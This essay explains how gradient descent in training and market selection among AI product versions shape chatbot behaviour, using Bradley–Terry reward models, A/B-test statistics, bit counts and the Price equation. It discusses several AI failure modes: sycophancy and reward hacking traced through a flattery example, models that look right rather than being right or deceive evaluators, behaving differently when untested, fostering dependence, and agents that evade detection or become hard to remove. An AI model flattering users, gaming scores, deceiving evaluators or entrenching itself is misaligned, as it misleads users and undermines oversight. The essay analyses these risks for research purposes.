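# How market selection among AI products differs from gradient descent in training

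## The two processes and how they connect

Gradient descent and market selection both shape how AI products behave. Developers use gradient descent to train a model. A computer works out how to change each of the model's internal numbers to improve a score, changes them all slightly, and repeats. Market selection happens to finished products. Developers try candidate versions on live users and keep the ones that do well, and customers move between rival companies' products, so some versions spread and others disappear. Either process can make a chatbot more accurate or more flattering over the years, and it is often hard to tell from the outside which one did. The two processes also influence each other, because companies record how users react to one version and use some of those records to train the next.

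### Training

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the function. Most of these are weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them.

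To train a model, developers first choose a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. One step of gradient descent is then

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

A model with a single parameter w illustrates gradient descent. Let the loss be (w − 3)², so that the best value is 3, and let w start at 1. The gradient there is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Training a real model applies the same calculation to every parameter at once, using a small batch of examples at each step. In plain gradient descent, each parameter moves in proportion to how sensitive the loss is to it at that moment.

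Training has several stages, all of which use gradient descent. In pretraining, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about state governors, a gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3, an open model that has been through the later stages, answered in two sentences.

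Developers then fine-tune the model on examples. They collect good answers to many kinds of request and continue training on them, still token by token, so the model's output becomes more like the examples in wording and format.

In reinforcement learning the model writes whole answers of its own, something scores them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer. No program can check whether an answer is tactful or clear, so developers build a reward model, a second model that predicts a human judgment. People see two answers to the same question and pick one, and the reward model learns to give the picked answer the higher score. The usual assumption about these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is

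probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer people picked, averaged over all the recorded choices. Those choices may come from a fixed collection or keep arriving during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the first arrangement offline and the second online.

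Lambert stresses that this stage works on the whole response, while fine-tuning on examples works on single tokens. As a result, the model can learn which answers are better and which to avoid without anyone writing the ideal one, but training also reinforces anything in an answer that reliably raises the score, whether or not the developers intended it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises the measured score without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure.

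### Market selection

Users only use a model as part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A market can therefore keep or drop only a product version, meaning the model together with its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of every conversation), tools, memory, price and interface, in the form that reaches users. A developer can change most of these without changing the model's parameters.

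Selection among product versions happens at two levels. The first is version testing, in which a developer chooses between its own candidates. The standard tool is the A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to two versions and compares what they do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release procedure in which an A/B test follows the internal checks and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Another common measure is retention, the share of users who come back after a stated time. If 10,000 people use a version on Monday and 4,000 of them use it again on Tuesday, its next-day retention is 40%. A thumbs-up applies to one answer, while retention reflects everything that might bring a person back, including price and speed. With either measure, someone at the company still has to look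 at the results and choose a version.

The second level is customer choice, in which users and buyers move between rival products and nobody is in charge. In the simulated market that *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes for testing AI services, an expert may pay more for a capable system while a general user prefers a cheap or fast one, so there need not be a single winner. The customer is also not always the person who talks to the product. A firm that builds a customer-service bot on another company's model chooses for its callers, who have little say.

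People also copy each other's choices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models this with users who tell one another which AI model they use, what general attitude they ask it to take and how satisfied they are. Less successful users then imitate more successful ones. They don't share the details of what the assistant does, because users usually don't know these themselves. If real customers behave at all like this, products spread partly through reported satisfaction, which is not the same as good service.

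### What varies, what carries over, what spreads

The word "selection" comes from evolutionary biology, and it is worth checking how well it fits. The usual test goes back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation).
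3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

Lewontin pointed out that evolution doesn't require genes. Anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and the inheritance can be cultural. Selection also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, selection still occurs when one divides faster. Likewise, in a growing market, one chatbot can grow faster than another without taking any of its users.

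AI products vary because rival companies build different systems and developers within one company try many small changes to the training recipe. Unlike mutations, these are changes that someone expected to work, so testing versions is more like cattle breeding than natural selection. There are also few variants relative to the number of copies. OpenAI counted five major updates in roughly the first year of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Meanwhile, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT with a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses "lineage" to mean either the running copies of a model family, all following the same policy, or the successive versions of one system.

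AI models can inherit traits from earlier models in several ways. The most direct is for developers to copy the old parameters and train them further. But Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, observes that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. (He calls this condition "retention", which is unrelated to user retention.) Traits can also pass between companies through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Unlike an animal, whose learning during its lifetime does not enter its genes, a model can pass on what it learns in training, because its successor may start from its parameters.

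AI products show differential propagation, since some versions gain users and successors while others vanish. Hendrycks argues that being useful helps a product spread, and that merely appearing useful can too. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, makes the same point with its example of "useful-seeming" models that people copy more than others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a distinction in biology between a replicator, the thing that gets copied, and an interactor, the entity that interacts as a whole with its environment and so affects which copies get made. Here the interactor is the product version, and the replicators are parts of it, such as parameters, training data, or a paragraph of the system prompt. A habit can therefore spread as a correlated trait, meaning that it is part of a version people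 like for some other reason.

Hendrycks treats heredity, one of the three conditions, as plainly satisfied because he counts any resemblance between one generation and the next. Lewontin's 1970 wording is stricter, requiring that success itself be heritable. A new chatbot may closely resemble its popular predecessor and still fail because competitors have moved on. Whether success is heritable among AI products therefore has to be settled with market data rather than by definition. Lewontin made a similar complaint about biology, where he saw a great deal of theory about selection on units other than the individual and almost no direct evidence for it.

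He also described cases in which two levels of selection work against each other. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle crowds out the normal kind inside a cell, but moulds that carry only the mutant die. Version testing and customer choice could conflict in a similar way. Versions with a certain habit might do better in every comparison between a company's own versions and still drive customers away, particularly since people who have already left do not take part in the tests.

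### One habit through the whole cycle

One example is a chatbot that ends its answers with a compliment. The numbers in this example are invented, but each step is a real practice.

Suppose a company pays raters to compare answers to requests for help with a cover letter. Some answers end with a compliment, such as "You've clearly put real thought into this." The raters are not looking for compliments, but when two answers are otherwise equal, they pick the one with the compliment 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a lead of 0.2 points, so a reward model that fits the data well will add about 0.2 to the score of any answer that ends this way.

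Reinforcement learning then trains the model to collect the small bonus for compliments. A compliment takes only one sentence and earns the bonus on nearly every request, whereas better advice is hard to produce and takes a different form each time. Unless something counteracts this, the model may end up complimenting almost everyone, even though the raters favored compliments by only 55 to 45.

The company then runs a live test of the new version, which has the complimenting habit and a better web search, against the current one. The new version gets more thumbs-up ratings, and its next-day retention is 40.4% instead of 40.0%, so the company releases it. The compliments may have brought people back, or the search may have done so and the complimenting habit was released with it as a correlated trait. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it compared two whole versions.

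After the release, customers begin to respond to the habit. Some find the compliments cloying and switch to a rival product, while others feel encouraged and use the chatbot more. Total use may barely change, but the remaining users, especially the heaviest ones, are now more likely to be people who enjoy praise.

Their reactions are logged by the company and used in further training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often collect user feedback after release and use further fine-tuning to improve their models. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in one update of GPT-4o. In the example, the developers train a new reward model on the logged thumbs. Among the remaining users, answers with a compliment now win 60 times in 100, a lead of 0.4 points, which is twice the original bonus. Gradient descent then optimizes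 the model for a score that directly rewards compliments, which first entered the product as a side effect.

The habit of flattery doesn't have to keep growing. A line against it in the raters' instructions would stop it at the start, an attentive tester could catch it before release, and if enough users leave, the company will look for the reason. But once the company uses the logs for training, the compliments can't be cleanly attributed to either the market or the training, because the market supplied the score that the training then improved.

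### Selection inside training

Training also involves selection. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers to one request, a reward model scores them, and only the top answer is kept. In rejection sampling, which Lambert treats as a standard method, developers fine-tune the model on the selected answers, so gradient descent adjusts the parameters based on the selection. Developers also compare finished training runs on automatic tests and discard the weaker ones before any user sees them.

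So gradient descent is best compared with market selection specifically, not with selection in general. Gradient descent changes parameters, while market selection keeps or drops whole product versions according to how people respond. The table compares them, with a column for each level of market selection. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| | Gradient descent | Market selection: version testing | Market selection: customer choice |
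|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Every parameter of one model, slightly | Which of a developer's candidate versions goes live | How many people and firms use each rival product |
| Signal | A computed loss or reward for each example or answer | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and retention, averaged over groups of users | Sign-ups, cancellations, contracts, amount of use |
| Time per step | Seconds to minutes | Days to weeks for a test; two to three months between major updates of GPT-4o | Weeks to years |
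| Who decides | The update formula, once developers have chosen the data and the score | Staff of the developer | Users and corporate buyers, each for themselves |
| What is inherited | All parameters, with small changes | The winner's parameters, prompts, data and design | Whatever the successful company builds on and its rivals imitate |

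## Theory: speed, information and noise

Gradient descent can take thousands of steps in the time of a single live test. Each step uses far more detailed information, because the gradient gives a direction for every parameter while a test only ranks a few finished versions. Live tests also have more random error, but they can measure outcomes that are hard to build into a training score, such as whether people come back the next week.

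### What the gradient adds

For a model with a billion parameters, one batch of examples yields a gradient with a billion entries. A computer computes them all by working backwards through the model once, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running it forwards.

Without the gradient, a developer would have to use trial and error to find which way to change the parameters. In a model with a billion parameters, changing them one at a time would take a billion trials. The developer could instead run only four trials, by making four copies of the model, nudging all the parameters of each copy at random and keeping the copy with the best score. But when the number of parameters, N, is large, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. For small nudges, the best of four improves the score on average by only about 1.03/√N times as much as a gradient step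 of the same length, or about 1/30,000 as much with a billion parameters.

Version testing is less blind than this, because staff propose changes they expect to work, and each candidate may come from its own training run. But a live test compares whole versions and doesn't show what to change.

Commenters on the essay *Optimisation* disagree about whether gradient descent is a kind of selection. One objects that it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replies that, loosely speaking, it selects among all the possible small steps. If so, the computer finds the best of an enormous number of steps without trying any of them, which a company can't do with users.

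### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n versions carries at most log₂(n) bits, which is one bit for two versions and two bits for four. The choice carries less if some versions are more likely to win than others. If new versions beat the old one nine times in ten, a test result carries about 0.47 bits on average.

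Fifteen rounds of testing with four candidates each therefore give at most 15 × 2 = 30 bits. At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, fifteen rounds would take about three years. Thirty bits are enough to pick out one sequence of winners from about a billion possible sequences, but training provides much more information.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report a run at Meta with on the order of 10,000 steps and 128 prompts per step, which took one or two days. For each prompt the model wrote four answers and trained on the best. This is also a choice among four, but the run made it about 1.28 million times, for a maximum of 2.56 million bits. That is some 85,000 times as many as the fifteen rounds of version testing. (A reward model made these choices, so the bits concern its scores. They can't contain more information about users than the reward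 model had extracted from users' recorded reactions.)

Other forms of reinforcement learning provide similar amounts of information. In the simplest form, the model attempts a task and a program reports success or failure, which gives at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, and so about 5.3 million bits.

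Pretraining provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning, since the model can learn from every token in the text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, compared with less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks. In the table below, the last row is an estimate and the others are upper limits.

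| Process | Signals | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Version testing | 15 rounds, four candidates each | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, Thinking Machines | About 10,000 problems, 32 attempts each | 320,000 |
| Reinforcement learning at Meta, Han and colleagues | 1.28 million choices among four answers | 2.56 million |
| Reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million attempts | 5.3 million |
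| Pretraining at about the scale of GPT-4 | About 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion |

Thinking Machines also tested whether reinforcement learning needs so little capacity. The company froze a model with 8 billion parameters and trained only an add-on with about 3 million. On mathematics problems, training the add-on worked as well as training the whole model. This is consistent with the bit count, since 320,000 bits should easily fit into 3 million parameters, but it doesn't prove that the model absorbed that many.

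A pass or fail is a single number, like the result of a live test, so it may seem odd that reinforcement learning can do so much more with it. The reason is in the update rule, which in its basic form is

change in parameters = step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of the log-probability of the answer

The reward is a single number. The last factor is a list with one entry per parameter, which the computer can calculate exactly because the model itself produced the answer. The reward determines whether the update makes that answer more or less likely, and by how much.

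In principle, a company could use a customer's return the next week as a reward in the same way, but dozens of answers, the price and the customer's holiday plans may all have affected that return. Han and colleagues caution that signals can be much harder to model when they are very long-term, such as retention, or unrelated to particular answers. For now, whole-version tests remain the natural way to use such signals.

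### How far one round of selection can go

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so it can measure how much selection changes what a company is likely to release. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

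Suppose a developer draws n candidates independently from a large pool of possible versions and keeps the one with the highest score. Give each version in the pool a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the pool that it beats. For the winner to rank below u, all n candidates must rank below u, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore makes a version of rank u about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of ln(u) among winners is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the ratio is

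KL divergence = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For eight candidates, this is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats (1.7 bits). For four candidates, it is about 0.64 nats, so fifteen rounds come to about 9.5 nats if each round draws fresh candidates.

Researchers normally use this formula for best-of-N sampling, where the candidates are a model's answers, and many took it to be exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Selection can at most make the good output certain, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln(2), about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the candidates are unlikely to include the same outcome twice.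 Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way and extends it to other measures of divergence.

The derivation assumes independent draws and no ties, but real product versions are not independent. If four candidates are near-copies of each other, choosing among them achieves less than the formula allows. If the developer deliberately makes them as different as possible, choosing among them can achieve more, up to ln(n). In either case, choosing among n candidates can make any given kind of version at most n times as likely to win. If only 1% of the versions a company might build have some useful property, testing eight independent candidates gives at most a 7.7% chance of releasing one that has it.

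Gradient descent has no comparable limit. The model can move far from where it started over thousands of steps, and developers often add a KL divergence penalty to the training score to keep it close.

### Noise in live tests

The calculations so far assume that the developer can tell which version is best. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on information theory and evolution, describes natural selection in a finite population as a noisy channel whose capacity depends on the population's size. For AI products, the number of candidates limits how many bits a choice could carry, and the number of users limits how reliable the choice is.

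A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each arm of an A/B test is

users per arm = 16 × variance / (difference)²

The factor of 16 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a return rate of 40%, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A 1% relative rise takes the rate to 40.4%, a difference of 0.004. The formula gives 16 × 0.24 / 0.000016, or 240,000 users per arm, so a test with four arms needs nearly a million.

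The number of users needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a rise one tenth as large takes 24 million users per arm. A large chatbot has that many users, but a start-up doesn't. The same arithmetic makes rare problems very hard to detect through retention. Suppose a version drives away every user who runs into a certain fault, but only one user in 10,000 runs into it. Retention falls by 0.004 percentage points, and detecting that would take 2.4 billion users per arm.

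Gradients are noisy too, because each comes from a small batch. But each step is small and the next one uses a new batch, so random errors tend to cancel over many steps. A company running a live test, by contrast, usually has to make one large decision from one set of results.

Errors that don't cancel accumulate during training. If a reward model consistently overrates compliments, every batch pushes the model toward giving more of them, and thousands of steps make the mistake worse. Version testing has one advantage here. Each live test is imprecise, but a new test with new users is unlikely to repeat the same random error.

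### The winner's curse

Picking the best of several noisy results leads to overestimates, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a company tests four candidates whose true effects on retention are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The measurement errors are independent and also have a standard deviation of one point, about what 2,400 users per arm would give. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The largest of four draws from a normal distribution averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears, on average, 1.03 × √2 ≈ 1.46 points better than the average candidate.

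Half of the variance in the measurements is real and half is error, so the expected true gain is 0.73 points, half the measured gain. With perfect measurement the company would have gained 1.03 points, so the noise also reduces the expected improvement by about 30%. If the company repeats this for fifteen rounds, each time building new candidates around the last winner, the measured gains will add up to about 22 points, while the real improvement will be about 11.

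A hundred times as many users would cut the error to a tenth of a point. But once developers have made the obvious improvements, the real differences between candidates may also shrink to a tenth of a point, and then half of the winner's apparent lead would again be due to luck.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to split any change in a population's average into two parts. In the form that Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses, it is

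change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

z is a trait of each version, such as how often it gives compliments. Relative success w is the growth of a version's share of users, scaled so that the average is 1. Δz is the difference in z between a version and its successor. Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both weighted by the original shares.

The covariance is the selection term, which covers differences in success between rival versions. It is positive when versions with more of the trait gain users, and zero when success is unrelated to the trait. The average of w × Δz is the transmission term, which covers changes between one version and the next, such as those made by retraining. Each change is weighted by the number of users that the version's line ends up with.

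For example, suppose two chatbots each have half the users. Chatbot A pays a compliment in 20% of its answers and chatbot B in 40%, so the average is 30%. Over three months B's share grows to 55%, which makes w equal to 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B. The selection term is then one percentage point, and without retraining the average would rise to 31%. But during those months each company also retrained its model and cut its rate of compliments by five points. The transmission term is minus five points, so the average falls to 26%. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that market selection had reduced compliments, when it had pushed the average up by one point.

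Frank stresses that the equation is a tautology. It rearranges the definition of a change in an average and holds whatever happens, so it can't predict which term will be larger. It also classifies changes by how they happen, regardless of where they come from. If a company retrains a model on logged thumbs-up ratings, the resulting change counts in the transmission term even though customers supplied the data.

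The equation does show precisely how selection and gradient descent are related. Frank derives from it a general rule for a step of learning,

change = M × f + b + ξ

where f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter or trait, M rescales the slopes, b covers systematic changes from other sources, such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M is a table of the variances and covariances of the traits in the population. As the variants cluster more and more tightly around one point, the slopes become ordinary gradients and the rule describes updates to a single set of parameters. In plain gradient descent, M is simply the same step size for every parameter.

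Selection can only change traits that vary among the existing versions, and it changes correlated traits too. Suppose versions with better web search also tend to give more compliments. Both traits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. If users respond only to search, with a slope of 0.2, selection raises search quality by 0.2 and compliments by 0.1. Gradient descent can also have side effects, since one parameter may affect many behaviours, but it doesn't need a population of versions in which the useful trait already varies.

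### Fast training and slow selection

Frank also extends the equation to two levels, with many quick updates inside each group for every round of selection between groups. Applied to AI products, with each version as a group, it says roughly that

change in average = selection between versions + average of (update 1 + update 2 + … + update K)

where K might be 10,000. Even if each update is tiny, the sum can easily exceed the effect of selection. The changes also accumulate when the next version starts from the trained parameters.

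A simple model shows how training can undo the effects of selection. Suppose that in each cycle market selection raises the rate of compliments by s points, and retraining then closes a fraction r of the gap between the current rate and the rate that the training score favours. The gap eventually settles at

gap = s × (1 − r)/r

If selection adds one point per cycle, the rate of compliments settles about 0.1 points above the rate that training favours when retraining closes 90% of the gap, and nine points above it when retraining closes 10%. If the training score doesn't depend on compliments, r is zero and retraining doesn't lower the rate. At four cycles a year, selection then raises the rate by 20 points in five years, provided that versions keep differing enough for selection to continue.

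Weak selection can also outweigh training when training changes a trait in no consistent direction. Suppose each retraining moves the rate up or down at random by about five points, while selection adds one point every time. After t cycles, the random changes typically total about 5 × √t points, and selection has added t points. The two are equal after 25 cycles, or just over six years at four cycles a year. Few AI products have kept the same users, rivals and purpose for that long, so this case probably matters less than the one where training ignores the trait.

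Over long periods it also matters whether successful versions can survive redesign. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power to give each one. Redesign can change a system completely and in a definite direction, unlike mutations in DNA, which are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris shows that average success, meaning the resources that systems receive for their descendants, need not rise under these conditions. In the simplest counterexample, every system designs only one kind of successor, each worse than the last, so there are never different versions to select from.

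Harris then assumes that success has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Under these conditions the population concentrates on the most successful designs it can reach. The result concerns the very long run, and developers still do most of the designing today, so it applies to current products only by analogy. But it suggests why a company's ability to keep an old model on sale, or return to it after a bad update, may matter. If every version must be retrained into something different, selection can preserve much less.

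### When a few bits choose the objective

Counting bits arguably makes market selection look weaker than it is. A bit count measures how finely a process can specify a result, not how large the consequences are. Suppose a company tests two versions of a product, one of which it trained with users' thumbs-up ratings as part of the reward. It releases the winner and uses the winner's reward in the next training run. That choice provides at most one bit of information, but it affects the direction of all 10,000 updates that follow. In the model above, it changes the rate of compliments that training favours, and faster training only brings the product to that rate sooner.

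Biology may work in a similar way. Steven Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) on the forum LessWrong, argues that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and reward function, which then runs within a lifetime. He notes that others, such as Steven Pinker, give learning a smaller role.

Frank describes a computer version of the same arrangement. Each neural network in a population inherits its starting parameters, its learning rate and the way its performance is calculated. It then trains by gradient descent, but passes on only what it inherited. Selection between the networks thus improves how they learn, which raised their performance in tests.

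Fast learning can make slow selection more effective. Frank cites a simulation by Hinton and Nowlan in which only one string of 20 bits counts as a success. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and selection can't favour one wrong string over another because they all do equally badly. When each string can change at random during its lifetime, strings that start closer to the target succeed more often. Selection can then favour them, although they don't pass on the changes made during their lifetimes.

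Reinforcement learning can also improve a model a lot with few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, points out that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps. It suggests that this is because a pass or fail concerns exactly the result the developers want, while most of the information in pretraining has little to do with that result. According to the essay, this works only when the model is already close to being able to do the task, so ten steps couldn't teach a model English.

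The objection is right about objectives, but market results are a much less direct signal than a pass or fail on a mathematics problem. A version with a worse training objective can win because it has a better interface. The company can also only choose among objectives that someone has thought to try.

Noise also limits how reliably a company can choose a training objective. If it tests two training methods whose true effects and measurement errors both have a standard deviation of one point, as in the winner's curse example, it will pick the better method only 75% of the time. The test gives about 0.19 bits of information about which method is better, instead of the one bit a noiseless test would give. In the other 25% of cases, every later training run efficiently optimizes the worse objective. With a hundred times as many users, the company would choose correctly about 97% of the time,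 counting only effects that appear before the test ends.

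## Theory: which behaviours each process should favour

Training and market selection can each shape a behaviour only if it meets three conditions. It must occur in something that people or programs score, affect the score before the measurement ends, and vary between the candidates. The candidates are a model's possible answers in reinforcement learning and rival product versions in a market. Everyday tone meets all three conditions in both processes, while an error that users never notice may meet them only in training.

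### The conditions as a formula

Consider a behaviour that each answer either has or lacks, such as a closing compliment. Let p be the share of answers that have it and b the number of points it adds to the score. If one parameter sets the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), reinforcement learning pushes that parameter with an average strength of

push = b × p × (1 − p)

The push is zero if the behaviour never occurs (p = 0), if it has no effect on the score (b = 0) or if every answer has it (p = 1). For example, if all four answers to a prompt end with a compliment worth 0.2 points, each reward and the average reward rise by 0.2. The update depends only on the difference between each reward and the average, so the compliments don't change it.

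The factor p × (1 − p) is the variance of the behaviour, and multiplying it by b gives the covariance between the behaviour and the score. This covariance is the selection term of the Price equation, applied to answers instead of product versions. In a market, p is the share of users whose chatbot compliments them, and b is how much faster such chatbots grow than others. If every chatbot does this, users who dislike it can't select against it by switching and can only stop using chatbots.

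The formula also shows why rare behaviours are hard to reach. A behaviour found in half of all answers gets a push of 0.25 × b, while one found in a millionth of them gets a push 250,000 times weaker. Developers can get around this by writing examples of the behaviour they want and fine-tuning the model on them. The loss is then −ln(p) and the push becomes 1 − p, which is nearly 1 even when the model almost never behaves that way. Customers can't do the equivalent, because they can only choose among products that already exist.

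### Six behaviours

Both training and market selection can easily affect everyday tone, because nearly every answer has a tone, people react to it at once, and it differs both between two answers from one model and between rival chatbots. Training should affect it more because training is much faster. The two processes may still favour different tones, since a rater judges one answer while a customer may have read hundreds. For example, a joke might help an answer win comparisons, but a customer could find that kind of joke tiresome by the twentieth conversation.

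A fault that appears once in a million conversations is much harder to reach. Han and colleagues' run at Meta scored about 5.1 million answers, so the fault would have appeared about five times if the prompts resembled ordinary conversations. Live tests are even less likely to detect it, because such a rare fault barely changes retention. But if 500 million people each had five conversations a week with a chatbot, the fault would appear about 2,500 times a week, and some of those users would probably complain. Staff could then write tests for the fault and training examples to remove it, without anyone choosing between versions.

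A user may take months to become dependent on a chatbot for company or for decisions. Raters who judge single answers can't score this dependence, and a two-week test ends too soon to measure it. Customers keep choosing whether to stay, so market selection can act on effects that appear later. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users stay each month, and a version that fosters dependence raises this to 91% from the fourth month on. After a year, the ordinary version has kept 28.2% of its original users and the other has kept 31.2%, about a tenth more. Training can still favour dependence indirectly if it rewards warmth or invitations to keep talking, which affect the score immediately.

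Training can reduce errors that users can't detect, provided a program or an expert checks the answers. User ratings and retention can't do this, because users don't give a low rating or leave over a mistake they haven't noticed. Ratings and retention may even favour such mistakes. Hendrycks points out that people who try to reward an AI for being right end up rewarding it for saying what they think is right. For example, customers who go by appearances would choose a chatbot that is right in 85% of its answers and looks right in 95% over one that is right in 90% and looks right in 92%.

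Harris shows something similar for AI systems that design their own successors. If a system's success is the sum of its real usefulness and its deception of human evaluators, evolution will favour both. Harris suggests using results on well-defined tasks instead of human judgment to decide which systems continue. Corporate buyers can do something similar by testing a product on questions they already know the answers to.

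A model may also behave differently in tested and untested situations. It might keep to its budget in a short test but overspend during a three-day task. Two models that differ only in untested situations get the same score, so developers can't use the score to choose between them. Users may notice the difference in real use, but not if they never read the record of a long task.

Price and response time affect customers directly, but they are not part of the text that training scores. The company sets the price, and speed depends on the model's size, the hardware and the length of the answer. Training affects price and response time only if developers include them in the score, for instance by deducting points for length. At 50 tokens per second, cutting an answer from 500 tokens to 250 saves five seconds.

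### Generalisation

Training also changes behaviour in situations that nobody scored, because the same parameters produce a model's answers everywhere. This is called generalisation. If a model takes one small step of gradient descent on situation A, its loss in situation B changes by approximately

change in loss B = −step size × (gradient A · gradient B)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With gradients of (3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 4), the product is 6, so one step of size 0.01 lowers the loss in B by 0.06 even though training used no example from B. If the first entry for B were −2, the loss in B would rise by 0.06.

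Developers often want generalisation. For example, a model trained to admit uncertainty in English may also do so in French. But generalisation can also do harm. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training score can't correct this because it doesn't cover those situations.

So when a behaviour fails the three conditions, training may still change it a great deal, but not reliably in ways that help users.

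### Predictions

These conditions, together with the different speeds of the two processes, lead to seven predictions:

1. Training on ratings can change a chatbot's tone within a single run, while customers moving between rivals will change the average tone much more slowly. This would be wrong if tone followed market shares more closely than it followed changes in training.
2. If the training score includes users' approval, the model will flatter people more, even when this misleads them, unless another part of the score counteracts it. Flattery that stayed level under such training would count against the prediction.
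3. Very rare faults will become rarer after staff discover them and add tests or examples. Users switching products will make little difference.
4. Versions that foster dependence will look no better than others in tests of a week or two, but will keep more users over several months. If people leave once they notice their dependence, the prediction is wrong.
5. Where people have no outside way to check answers, a chatbot will not gain users by being more accurate. It will gain them among buyers who test products against known answers.
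6. Training against bad conduct in tests will reduce it more in tests than elsewhere. An equal reduction everywhere would mean that generalisation extends the reach of training much further than the three conditions suggest.
7. Users will respond to changes in price and speed even when the model's parameters stay the same.

### Selfishness and domestication

The conditions determine which behaviours can spread, but not whether they will be good for people. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems, meaning those that behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He argues that natural selection usually produces selfishness, and that competition will weaken the safety measures that might otherwise prevent it.

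Hendrycks imagines companies that gradually stop checking their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because months go by without a mistake. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will generally do less well for its owner. A company is also more likely to keep a system whose removal would disrupt its work than one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks adds that careful developers can't solve the problem alone, because less scrupulous rivals would build agents that outcompete theirs.

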